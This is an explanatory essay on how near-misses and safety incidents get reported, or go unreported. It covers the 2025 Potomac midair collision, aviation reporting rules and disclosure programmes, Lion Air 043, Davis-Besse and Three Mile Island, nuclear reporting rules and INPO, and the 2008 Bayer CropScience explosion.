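On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, just short of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet, and an instructor on board replied twice that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the crew probably did not hear the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet, because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment.

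The helicopter was following a published route down the east bank of the river, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that altitude over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

After the crash, the NTSB gathered records of earlier encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The main records, shown below, cover different periods and overlap, so their figures cannot be added together.

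| Record | Who had access | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports to company programmes | Airlines and a shared data programme | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA and the shared programme | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and the shared programme | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 |
| Reports to NASA | Public | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
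| Army near-miss reports | Army | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA and the shared programme | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA and the shared programme | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | FAA | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 |

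The final report shows that the famous figure of 15,214 encounters came from radar data processed by analysts at the shared programme, although FlightGlobal quoted Homendy in March 2025 as saying that it came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". The count includes many encounters that were probably routine, such as a helicopter pilot watching a jet pass most of a mile away. The 85 closest encounters are more alarming, and are unrelated to the 85 pilots' reports despite the matching number.

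The 348 encounters within 500 feet are the best check on what voluntary reporting captured, because the FAA also uses 500 feet to define a near midair collision. They took place over about seven years on just two routes. NASA had received 33 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in more than three decades, so an estimate of the danger based on its count would have been less than one event a year.

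The reports were much more useful for showing how a collision might happen. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing his aircraft and then appeared to turn into its path. Controllers described the difficulty of handling helicopters and aeroplanes from one position, as the controller was doing on the night of the crash. Other reports mentioned helicopters flying above their permitted altitude. In April 2024 a pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that air traffic control had not mentioned, and asked for better separation along the river. These reports were all available nine months before the collision.

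### Why the warnings did not add up

The FAA had most of the data but no agreed definition of a close encounter. Its staff used one radar archive mainly to study traffic efficiency and did not routinely count the encounters in it. The 90 relevant mandatory reports were scattered among 172,518 from the airspace around the airport. The agency's rules also required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but it could not produce documents showing that anyone had reviewed the Washington chart.

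Some people had seen the problem without the data. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on it, reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that an informal working group on helicopters had proposed safety changes to the route, which the FAA did not adopt. She also described a fear of retaliation among staff who raised safety issues in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Voluntary reporting programmes had by then protected controllers from discipline for more than a decade, but that protection covers what someone writes in an accepted report. It may not help much if a manager dislikes hearing repeated concerns about the same route.

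The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, required its pilots to report whenever the aircraft's collision-avoidance system ordered them to climb or descend, so they did not have to judge how close they had come. But the system does not issue these orders below 900 feet on descent, because too many would be false alarms. An encounter just before landing therefore created no duty to report. The same gap affected ASIAS, a programme in which the FAA and more than 250 organisations pool their data. Its analysts had noticed some risk farther up and down the river but could not see these alarms close to the airport. By the usual measure, Washington looked safer than average, with 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally.

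The Army had the least information. Its near-miss system contained no reports from the area, and it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. FAA analysts later examined 523 helicopter flights, most of them probably military, along the stretch of river where the collision happened, and found that 49% had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter crews also did not learn when they had set off an alarm in another aircraft's cockpit, so they could not report near-misses they were unaware of, whatever protection they had.

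Confidentiality also meant that the NTSB, the independent investigator, had no right to search ASIAS data for signs of a future accident. Airlines contribute to ASIAS on condition that it protects their data, and under a 2012 agreement the NTSB could request information only in connection with specific airline accidents and with the approval of the programme's board. Some outsiders could have counted encounters, since aircraft position data is on sale. After the crash, CBS News used FAA data to count 687 occasions in 52 months on which helicopters on similar missions had come within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

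### The findings and the response

On its case page for the collision, the NTSB lists the FAA's decisions first among the causes: placing the route so close to the approach, failing to review routes and available data regularly, failing to act on recommendations, and relying too much on pilots to keep apart by eye. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The contributing factors included a lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

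Two of the NTSB's 50 recommendations address the near-misses directly. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, keep a public database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved in an event while the data still exists. It also asked the Army to find out why its helicopter pilots don't report. A public database of radar encounters would provide a count that voluntary reports cannot, because it wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to come forward. Explaining why two aircraft came so close would still require the reports.

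The FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. It has also reduced the arrival rate and added tower staff, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. The Army now sends each near-miss report to the safety officer in the reporting person's unit, who must respond to it.

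Progress on analysing the data is less clear. The FAA published a study of helicopter routes that covered other airports but not Washington. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had analysed Washington too, but it had not provided that analysis when the board finished its report. The transport department's inspector general has since criticised the agency's handling of another kind of near-miss, in which aircraft or vehicles are wrongly on a runway. According to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the auditors found that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing data on these incidents.

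## Aviation: what airlines must report and what they may disclose

Pilots report near-misses to NASA voluntarily, but the law requires airlines to report certain events to the authorities. In the United States, an airline can also avoid a fine for some of its own violations by disclosing them.

### Serious incidents and the American list

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, separates serious incidents from lesser ones. It defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". Indonesia's rules use this definition, which appears in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the crash of a Lion Air flight by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. Because this requires judging something that didn't happen, the rules add a list of examples, including a system failure that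 caused, or could have caused, difficulty in controlling the aircraft.

The United States relies more on its list of reportable events. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires an operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or any of twelve kinds of serious incident. Most of these are physical events, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, or an airliner taking off from a taxiway, so the operator doesn't have to decide how close the aircraft came to crashing. Two of the twelve require judgement. An instruction from the collision-avoidance system counts only if following it was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision, and a runway incursion counts only if someone had to act immediately to avoid a collision.

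No item on the list covers an aircraft that descends too low over high ground but does not hit it. If a crew today repeated United's descent of October 1974, the airline would have to notify the NTSB only if something else on the list also happened. The item on collision avoidance also excludes encounters just before landing, like those over the Potomac, because the system issues no instructions so close to the ground. The regulation defines an incident much more broadly, to include anything that "could affect the safety of operations", but airlines must immediately report only the events on the list.

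In a short first notice, the operator identifies the aircraft and pilot, gives the time and place, and describes what it knows of the event. It must send a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed incident it must send one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the flight recordings, voice recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes or releases them. This is important because cockpit voice recorders record over old sound, so a few more hours of flying can erase the recording of a near-miss.

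### Europe's longer list and its deadlines

The European Union requires reports of many more kinds of events. Its aviation regulation covers occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety and that fall into set categories, including near collisions, fuel problems, system malfunctions, crew illness and baggage handling. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, refers airlines to a separate 2015 regulation for the detailed list. The duty to report falls first on individuals, including pilots, controllers, people who design and build aircraft, and the person who signs an aircraft's release after maintenance.

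The employee and the firm each have 72 hours to report, so an event can take six days to reach the authority. That is fast enough for studying patterns across the industry but too slow for stopping an aircraft due to fly the next morning. A separate EU regulation on investigations also covers accidents and serious incidents, and it requires people to notify the investigators without delay.

After reporting an occurrence, the firm must analyse it. If the firm finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and its planned action within 30 days of the employee's report. Final results are due, in principle, within three months. The authority can ask for an analysis that the firm has not sent, and must make sure that the firm does more if its remedy is inadequate.

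Every firm must also run a voluntary reporting channel for events outside the list and for staff who have no duty to report. The firm and the authority may combine mandatory and voluntary reports in one system. Someone in the firm must handle the reports independently and may share names with other staff only where an investigation absolutely requires it. National databases must not contain names.

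An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of a report they wrote or are mentioned in, except in two cases. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, where this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Each firm must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must appoint a body to hear complaints.

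According to the preamble, a person mentioned in a report should lose this protection if they had their own duty to report the event and deliberately did not. This gives two pilots who saw the same mistake a good reason to report it, even if nobody outside the cockpit noticed, because a pilot who stays silent could lose the protection if the other reports.

The regulation is less clear about whether it protects airlines. Its ban on proceedings over inadvertent violations doesn't mention individuals, so an airline might argue that the ban covers firms too. But the regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and its limit on using reports as evidence protects only reporters and the people they mention. Each country sets its own penalties for not reporting.

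In its review after five years, the European Commission found that the number and quality of reports had risen, but more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Under the regulation, the Commission was meant to assess in particular how far the rules had reduced accidents and deaths. That is much harder to establish, because fatal accidents are rare and their rate had been fairly constant for a decade before the regulation.

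### Leniency for the airline and for its employees

Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that has broken a safety rule can disclose the violation and receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. To qualify, the airline must disclose the violation before the FAA learns of it in some other way, and must stop the violation as soon as it discovers it. The violation must be inadvertent and must not call into question the airline's fitness to operate. The airline must propose a lasting remedy that satisfies the FAA, and carry it out. Federal law generally prevents the agency from publishing what the airline discloses.

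The programme thus removes most of the legal penalty for disclosing a violation and some of the bad publicity. The airline still bears the cost of stopping the violation, which may be far larger than either if it has to take aircraft out of service. The programme applies only to violations, so it gives an airline no reason to disclose a near-miss in which nobody broke a rule.

The Aviation Safety Action Program protects employees instead. An airline sets up its own programme by agreement with the FAA and usually with a union. A pilot or mechanic submits a report, and a committee with a member from each party decides by consensus whether to accept it and what to do about the problem. If the committee accepts the report, the employee avoids a fine or suspension by the FAA and, normally, discipline by the airline. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification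 or intentional disregard for safety. Most of what the NTSB learned from airline pilots about close calls over the Potomac came through these programmes. The committee's members, unlike NASA's analysts, belong to organisations that can change a procedure or order a repair.

One lapse can involve both programmes. A mechanic who realises he skipped an inspection can report it to the committee, and the airline can then disclose its own violation to the FAA. The committee's acceptance of the mechanic's report does not protect the airline.

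### Southwest Airlines keeps flying

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. By the FAA's count, the aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights while the inspections were overdue. On 15 March Southwest disclosed the missed inspections under the voluntary programme. To qualify for leniency it had to stop the violation, which meant grounding nearly a tenth of its fleet until it had inspected the aircraft. Instead, it flew them on another 1,451 flights over about a week while it worked through the inspections, which found cracks in six of the 46.

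The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the disclosure even though he knew that the aircraft were still flying. The transport department's inspector general later concluded that the maintenance inspector had grown too close to the airline. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager was a former FAA inspector who had worked under him.

Two other FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, exposed the arrangement. After getting little response inside the agency, they took their complaints outside it and testified to a House committee in April 2008. In March, when the committee was already investigating, the FAA had proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million. The airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

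Critics of safe harbours have good reason to cite this case. The programme let a friendly official treat a continuing danger as a paperwork matter, and the airline had a form on file that appeared to protect it from penalties. Defenders can correctly reply that the written conditions ruled out leniency for an airline that kept flying the aircraft, so the fault lay with the person who applied them. But this does not fully answer the objection, because disclosures were confidential and passengers, journalists and other airlines could not check whether Southwest had met the conditions. Only other officials in the same agency could, and two of them had to risk their careers to make it public.

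The reforms mostly dealt with the officials and left disclosures confidential. The FAA said that more senior people at both the agency and the airline would review disclosures, and it gave its inspectors a new way to raise concerns above their local office. In 2011 it adopted a two-year restriction on airlines being represented before the agency by former inspectors who had overseen them. Congress created an office in 2012 to investigate safety complaints from FAA employees.

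The affair also led the FAA to audit other airlines' compliance with similar orders, and in April 2008 American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to inspect and correct wiring. An airline considering a disclosure also has to take into account that an agency being criticized for leniency may be much stricter by the time it decides the case.

### Lion Air flight 043

Southwest knew exactly what it was disclosing, whereas the captain of Lion Air flight 043 reported a problem with his aircraft within hours but did not understand what had gone wrong.

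On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX left Denpasar, on the island of Bali, for Jakarta with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced the left-hand sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The new sensor's reading differed from the right-hand sensor's by about 21 degrees. As the aircraft left the ground, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It then triggered MCAS, software that moves the tail to push the nose down when the sensor indicates that the nose is too high. Boeing's pilot manuals did not mention MCAS.

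The captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. After the tail moved by itself three times, the captain used two cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim motor that moves it. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, the nose-down movement returned, and he switched the motor off again. The crew flew the rest of the way by hand, and the stick shaker rattled for about 96 minutes in all.

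The captain had worked through three checklists, none of which included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so he continued to Jakarta even though the off-duty pilot asked about turning back. KNKT called the decision "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker activated, and crews continued to their destination on only five, including this one. The captain twice made an urgency call by radio, so air traffic controllers knew the flight was in trouble, but he did not tell Lion Air's ground staff in Denpasar.

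After landing, he made an entry in the maintenance log for the engineers and filed an electronic report with the airline's safety department.

| What happened on flight 043 | Maintenance log | Report to the safety department |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| A warning light for the control-feel system came on | Yes | No |
| The captain's instruments were unreliable and the first officer took over | No | Yes |
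| The stick shaker ran from take-off to landing | No | No |
| The tail moved by itself and pushed the nose down | No | Partly: trim "running to the wrong direction" |
| The crew cut off the electric trim and used manual trim | No | No |

By then someone had also returned the cut-out switches to their normal position, which removed a clue that an engineer might have noticed.

The captain does not seem to have hidden anything. He told an engineer about the problem in person, wrote to the safety department and tried to reach the duty manager through a messaging group. KNKT attributes the gaps in the log to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. He thought the stick shaker resulted from the airspeed problem, so he left it out. He logged only the three faults for which the cockpit had displayed a message or a light. Immunity would not have improved his entry, and the threat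 of a penalty might have improved it only by making him list everything he saw, whether or not he thought it mattered.

The engineer in Jakarta worked from that entry. He flushed the left-hand air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft. He did not do a leak test that the procedure required, but even the complete procedures for the logged speed and altitude faults would not have found the bad angle sensor, because neither tested its readings. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed would have led him to it, but Boeing's software left out that message on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing had discovered the omission after the 737 MAX entered service, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in the next software update.

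Less than seven and a half hours after flight 043 landed, the same aircraft took off as flight 610. The cockpit recorder captured the pilots discussing deferred maintenance but not the previous evening's faults, which KNKT thinks they may not have known about. They encountered the same stick shaker warning and nose-down trim as the previous crew. The captain kept correcting the trim while the first officer searched for the airspeed checklist and read from it. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

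If the Lion Air crew had read a fuller log entry, they could have learned of a remedy that had worked the night before, though it might not have saved them. In March 2019, another false sensor reading set off the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, that crew used the cut-out switches, but the manual trim did not work and they lost control. A fuller entry would probably have helped more by giving the engineer reason to keep the Lion Air aircraft on the ground.

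### Why nobody treated it as a serious incident

Flight 043 fits one of the examples in the Indonesian Ministry of Transportation's *Civil Aviation Safety Regulation Part 830* (2017), because a system failure had made the aircraft hard to control. The operator was therefore legally required to tell KNKT with minimum delay and by the quickest means available. The ministerial regulation that brought Part 830 into force has an article on those who fail to report.

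But that night nobody at the airline who could have made the decision had a full account. The engineer had a log entry listing three faults. The duty manager was in Saudi Arabia. The safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 8.30 the next morning, some two hours after the crash. Even someone who read the report promptly might not have recognised a serious incident, because it described faulty instruments and ended with the words "landed safely runway 25L". The captain seems to have judged the flight by its outcome, much as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near-misses.

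Europe's 72-hour limits would not have helped here. The American list would have required immediate notification of the event as a flight control malfunction, but only if someone at Lion Air had known that the tail had moved by itself. The flight data recorder had captured both that movement and the activation of the stick shaker. An automatic alert from the aircraft to the airline, triggered by either one, would not have depended on the captain's understanding of the fault.

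Lion Air had also missed an earlier chance to ground the aircraft. Under its maintenance manual, a defect that recurred twice within 30 days was a repeat defect, and the aircraft was not to return to service until engineers had corrected the cause. Speed and altitude warnings had been appearing since 26 October. Before the sensor was changed, pilots told an engineer in Manado that the trouble should count as a repeat defect. He suggested that they fly on to Denpasar, where a repair would be easier. The October maintenance log that KNKT later received was missing 31 pages.

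In its preliminary findings a month after the crash, KNKT wrote that flight 043 had been unairworthy and should not have continued. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that Lion Air's president director, Edward Sirait, rejected the claim that the aircraft had been having problems. But the airline told its pilots to give engineers a "full comprehensive description" of technical defects, according to Business Standard. A captain who followed that instruction would have logged the stick shaker and the cut-out switches, though he could not have named MCAS as the cause.

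## Nuclear power: the Davis-Besse event of 1977 and reporting after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators saw a rising water level, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. The event did no serious harm. On 28 March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and about half the core melted.

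Commercial nuclear power in the United States was then little more than twenty years old. Engineers at both the manufacturer and the regulator learned of the Davis-Besse event and understood it, which did not happen with the fault on Lion Air flight 043. But neither organisation told other plants what their operators should do if the same event happened there.

### Why the water level misled the operators

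Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. These reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The water circulates in a loop connected to a tank called the pressurizer, which has steam at the top and a relief valve above that. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole loop held. If the valve sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure falls until water near the core boils. The bubbles push water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rises even though the reactor is losing water.

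President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared filling the pressurizer completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours. The commission found that the core would have survived even with the valve open if the operators had left the pumps alone.

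The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a second valve behind the first after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was running close to full power. Even there, very little radioactive iodine escaped, and about 500,000 times as much stayed in the cooling loop. The accident was therefore also a near-miss for the people living nearby, because the release could have been much larger.

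### Who knew before March 1979

The table draws mainly on the findings of the Kemeny Commission.

| Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| B&W | Operators at Davis-Besse had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling; relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants | Engineers proposed new instructions, but B&W sent customers neither the instructions nor news of the valve failures |
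| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility | The pressurizer level could rise while pressure fell | Sent his analysis to B&W, which took nine months to answer, and to the regulator |
| An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Operators were likely to make this error | Raised it in January 1978; the NRC did not notify utilities |
| Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island | Its own relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident | Installed the misleading light |

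Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the Davis-Besse event, suggested new instructions in November 1977. The one colleague who replied misunderstood him. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, pressed for new instructions in February 1978. He wrote that had the plant been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The department that dealt with customers worried that Dunn's instructions might overfill the system and asked other engineers to settle the question, but they had not done so by the time of the accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

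An NRC inspector, James Creswell, also had concerns about Davis-Besse. He got little response from his superiors and eventually took them to two of the agency's five commissioners, days before the Three Mile Island accident. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, criticised the agency in 1980 for having no systematic way of learning from events at operating plants.

Fear of penalties does not explain why the regulator failed to pass on a report it already had. It may help explain why B&W kept silent about the nine valve failures, since disclosing them could have reduced sales and led to lawsuits, but poor organisation would also explain it. Suppliers already had a legal duty to report certain safety defects, and in late 1979 the NRC investigated whether B&W had breached this duty (*Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*).

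A routine bulletin might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island in time. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and the Kemeny Commission found that forwarding a summary sometimes took months. The recipient in the training department often didn't read it for several more months. Operators got one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. Revised emergency instructions from the manufacturer would have been more likely to reach operators, because the plant would have had to add them to its own procedures.

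The utility later sought $4 billion from the NRC for not telling it about the Davis-Besse event, according to *TMI Lessons*, a blog post by Devanney that is highly critical of the agency. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the law on suing the government barred the claim. The utility's parent company also sued B&W and settled in 1983.

### What a plant must now report

The NRC first addressed the speed of reporting with its 1980 rule, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, which came with a dedicated telephone line from each plant to an operations centre staffed around the clock. In 1983 the agency set out two duties that still apply. Plants must telephone the NRC soon after certain events, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and must follow many of these calls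 with a written Licensee Event Report, under the code's *Licensee event report system*.

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or deliberately departs from its operating limits to deal with one |
| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; the reactor shuts down unexpectedly; the plant plans a press release about a safety event |
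| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days after discovery | Written report on most of the above, and on some other events such as operation outside the plant's limits |

If the Davis-Besse event happened again, the plant would have to call the regulator within four hours, because the emergency pumps would have sent water into the reactor. The operators would not need to understand why the water level was rising, or judge how close the core had come to damage, before calling. Other reporting triggers require judgement, for example about whether a fault "could have prevented" a safety system from working. Under that trigger, a plant need not report a single failed component if a working backup in the same system could have performed the same function.

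Before 1983, each plant's operating limits determined which events it had to report. The later rule is common to all plants and applies whatever the importance of the part that started the event. That would have mattered at Three Mile Island, where the relief valve did not count as "safety-related" equipment, so the utility's quality checks did not cover it.

The written report must describe the event clearly enough for a nuclear specialist who doesn't know the plant to understand it. It must explain any human errors among the root causes and give the maker and model of each failed component, which lets an analyst connect failures at different plants. The plant has to mention earlier events only if they happened at the same site. A report on one stuck valve would not have to list the eight other cases at B&W plants, so someone outside the plant has to make the connection. In 1979 the NRC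 set up an office to do this and chose Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose warning had gone unheeded, to run it.

The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) dropped or relaxed some duties to reduce reports on events with little or no safety significance. It also extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* contains a separate notification duty for plants licensed under newer rules.

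The rules give firms no immunity for reporting, and the NRC publishes most of the reports. In terms of the earlier model, plants report even though publicity is very damaging, probably because the chance of detection is also high. NRC inspectors have offices at every plant, and an unexpected shutdown of a large reactor is obvious to grid operators.

Slow deterioration is much easier to miss. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The previous autumn the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection, partly by giving misleading accounts of earlier ones. FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The deadline for reporting the hole began only when somebody discovered it, so the duty to report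 gave the company no reason to look, and only a duty to inspect could do so.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities also founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO reads event reports from all the plants, picks out those with wider lessons and sends its members recommendations. Its teams visit each plant roughly every two years and check whether managers have acted on the recommendations. The visits addressed the problem at Three Mile Island, where nobody checked whether news from other plants had reached the control room.

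INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but it grades each plant and tells the chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. A company with a poor grade therefore pays more and has to explain itself to its peers, though people living near the plant may never learn the grade. The arrangement has since led to proposals for a similar body for AI developers.

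The utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Pennsylvania about its mistakes. They also shared the cost of each other's accidents, because they jointly owned their insurer and federal law makes all reactor operators contribute to the damages from a large accident at any one of them. In the earlier model, the lack of competition lowers the cost of disclosure, and the shared liability raises B, the benefit a firm gets when its report prevents an accident elsewhere. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' shared fate.

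Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The episode suggests that INPO's criticism had far more effect once the regulator had acted. It also casts doubt on whether an industry body could replace a regulator, although INPO might well spot trouble earlier.

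### Why the NRC wanted INPO's reports to stay voluntary

INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on significant events, on the understanding that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information. In 1987 a federal appeals court agreed that the reports were commercial, because publication could affect the utilities' business, but it did not decide whether they were confidential.

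Under a 1974 test, an agency could withhold such information only if release would probably make it harder for the government to get it in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The second ground was hard to apply to monopolies. Critical Mass had a strong reply to the first ground, that the NRC could order INPO to hand over the reports.

The NRC did not want to use that power. INPO's reports drew on frank conversations with plant staff, and the agency feared that people would say less if they knew a regulator could demand the results and publish them. The NRC already had the basic facts from mandatory event reports, but it stood to lose candid explanations of why people had made mistakes.

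In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by seven votes to four. It kept the existing test for information that firms must supply, but held that when firms supply information voluntarily, an agency may withhold it if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. Critical Mass warned that agencies and industries could agree to keep reports voluntary in order to keep them secret. The majority answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to compel firms to submit information so that the public can read more.

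In her dissent, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the ruling made confidentiality depend on a firm's own habits and left judges unable to check independently whether secrecy served the exemption's purpose. Her objection is serious for near-misses, because a firm that has always hidden them would meet the majority's test of custom. But the majority's rule protected a flow of information that the NRC valued, and the dissent's approach might have led INPO to share less.

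### What *Argus Leader* changed

The Supreme Court removed most of the difference between voluntary and compelled information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The court ruled six to three that the supplier need not show substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent that would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

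If the information meets these conditions, a regulator can therefore now compel a firm to report a near-miss and still keep the report from the public. It no longer has to leave reporting voluntary to get the stronger protection that *Critical Mass* gave. The NRC's worry about candour remains, because a plant operator may speak less freely to an investigator whose notes the regulator can demand, even if the regulator never releases them.

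The ruling does not make the mandatory event reports secret, because the NRC routinely publishes them and promises no privacy to the plants that file them. Since 2016 the Act has also generally allowed an agency to withhold a document only if it foresees some harm from release. Lower courts have disagreed about whether, for commercial information, that harm must be to the firm's business or can be merely the loss of its privacy.

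## Chemicals: the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience and the rules on near-misses

On the night of 28 August 2008, a steel vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. About 70 feet away stood a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people when it leaked from a plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank stayed intact, so the explosion was also a near-miss for the surrounding towns. Bayer's chief executive later admitted that his company had wanted secrecy partly to prevent a public debate about MIC, whereas nuclear operators could argue that secrecy kept their staff candid.

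### Seventy feet from the tank

A botched restart caused the explosion, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone.

The vessel broke down waste methomyl, a chemical used to make an insecticide, by heating it in solvent. Workers had just installed the vessel and a new control system. The written procedure required operators to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl, but they skipped both steps. They also bypassed an interlock, an automatic control that would have kept methomyl out of a cold vessel. Faults elsewhere in the unit had raised the methomyl concentration to as much as 40%, nearly twice the intended level, but the operators thought the system contained little methomyl so early in the restart.

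By evening the mixture was heating itself. At about 10.25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent pipe and sent two colleagues to check it. They were approaching the vessel when it burst. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

Blocked vents were common at the plant, and staff treated them as a minor operating problem. Some operators also regularly bypassed the interlock because the vessel's heater was too weak for the job. John Bresland, the board's chairman, testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing in April 2009 that managers knew of the practice (*Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion*, 2012). Each earlier start-up under these conditions was arguably a near-miss, but they became routine because nothing went wrong. After a 1993 explosion in the same unit, under a previous owner, investigators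 had recommended a review of the procedures for bypassing interlocks.

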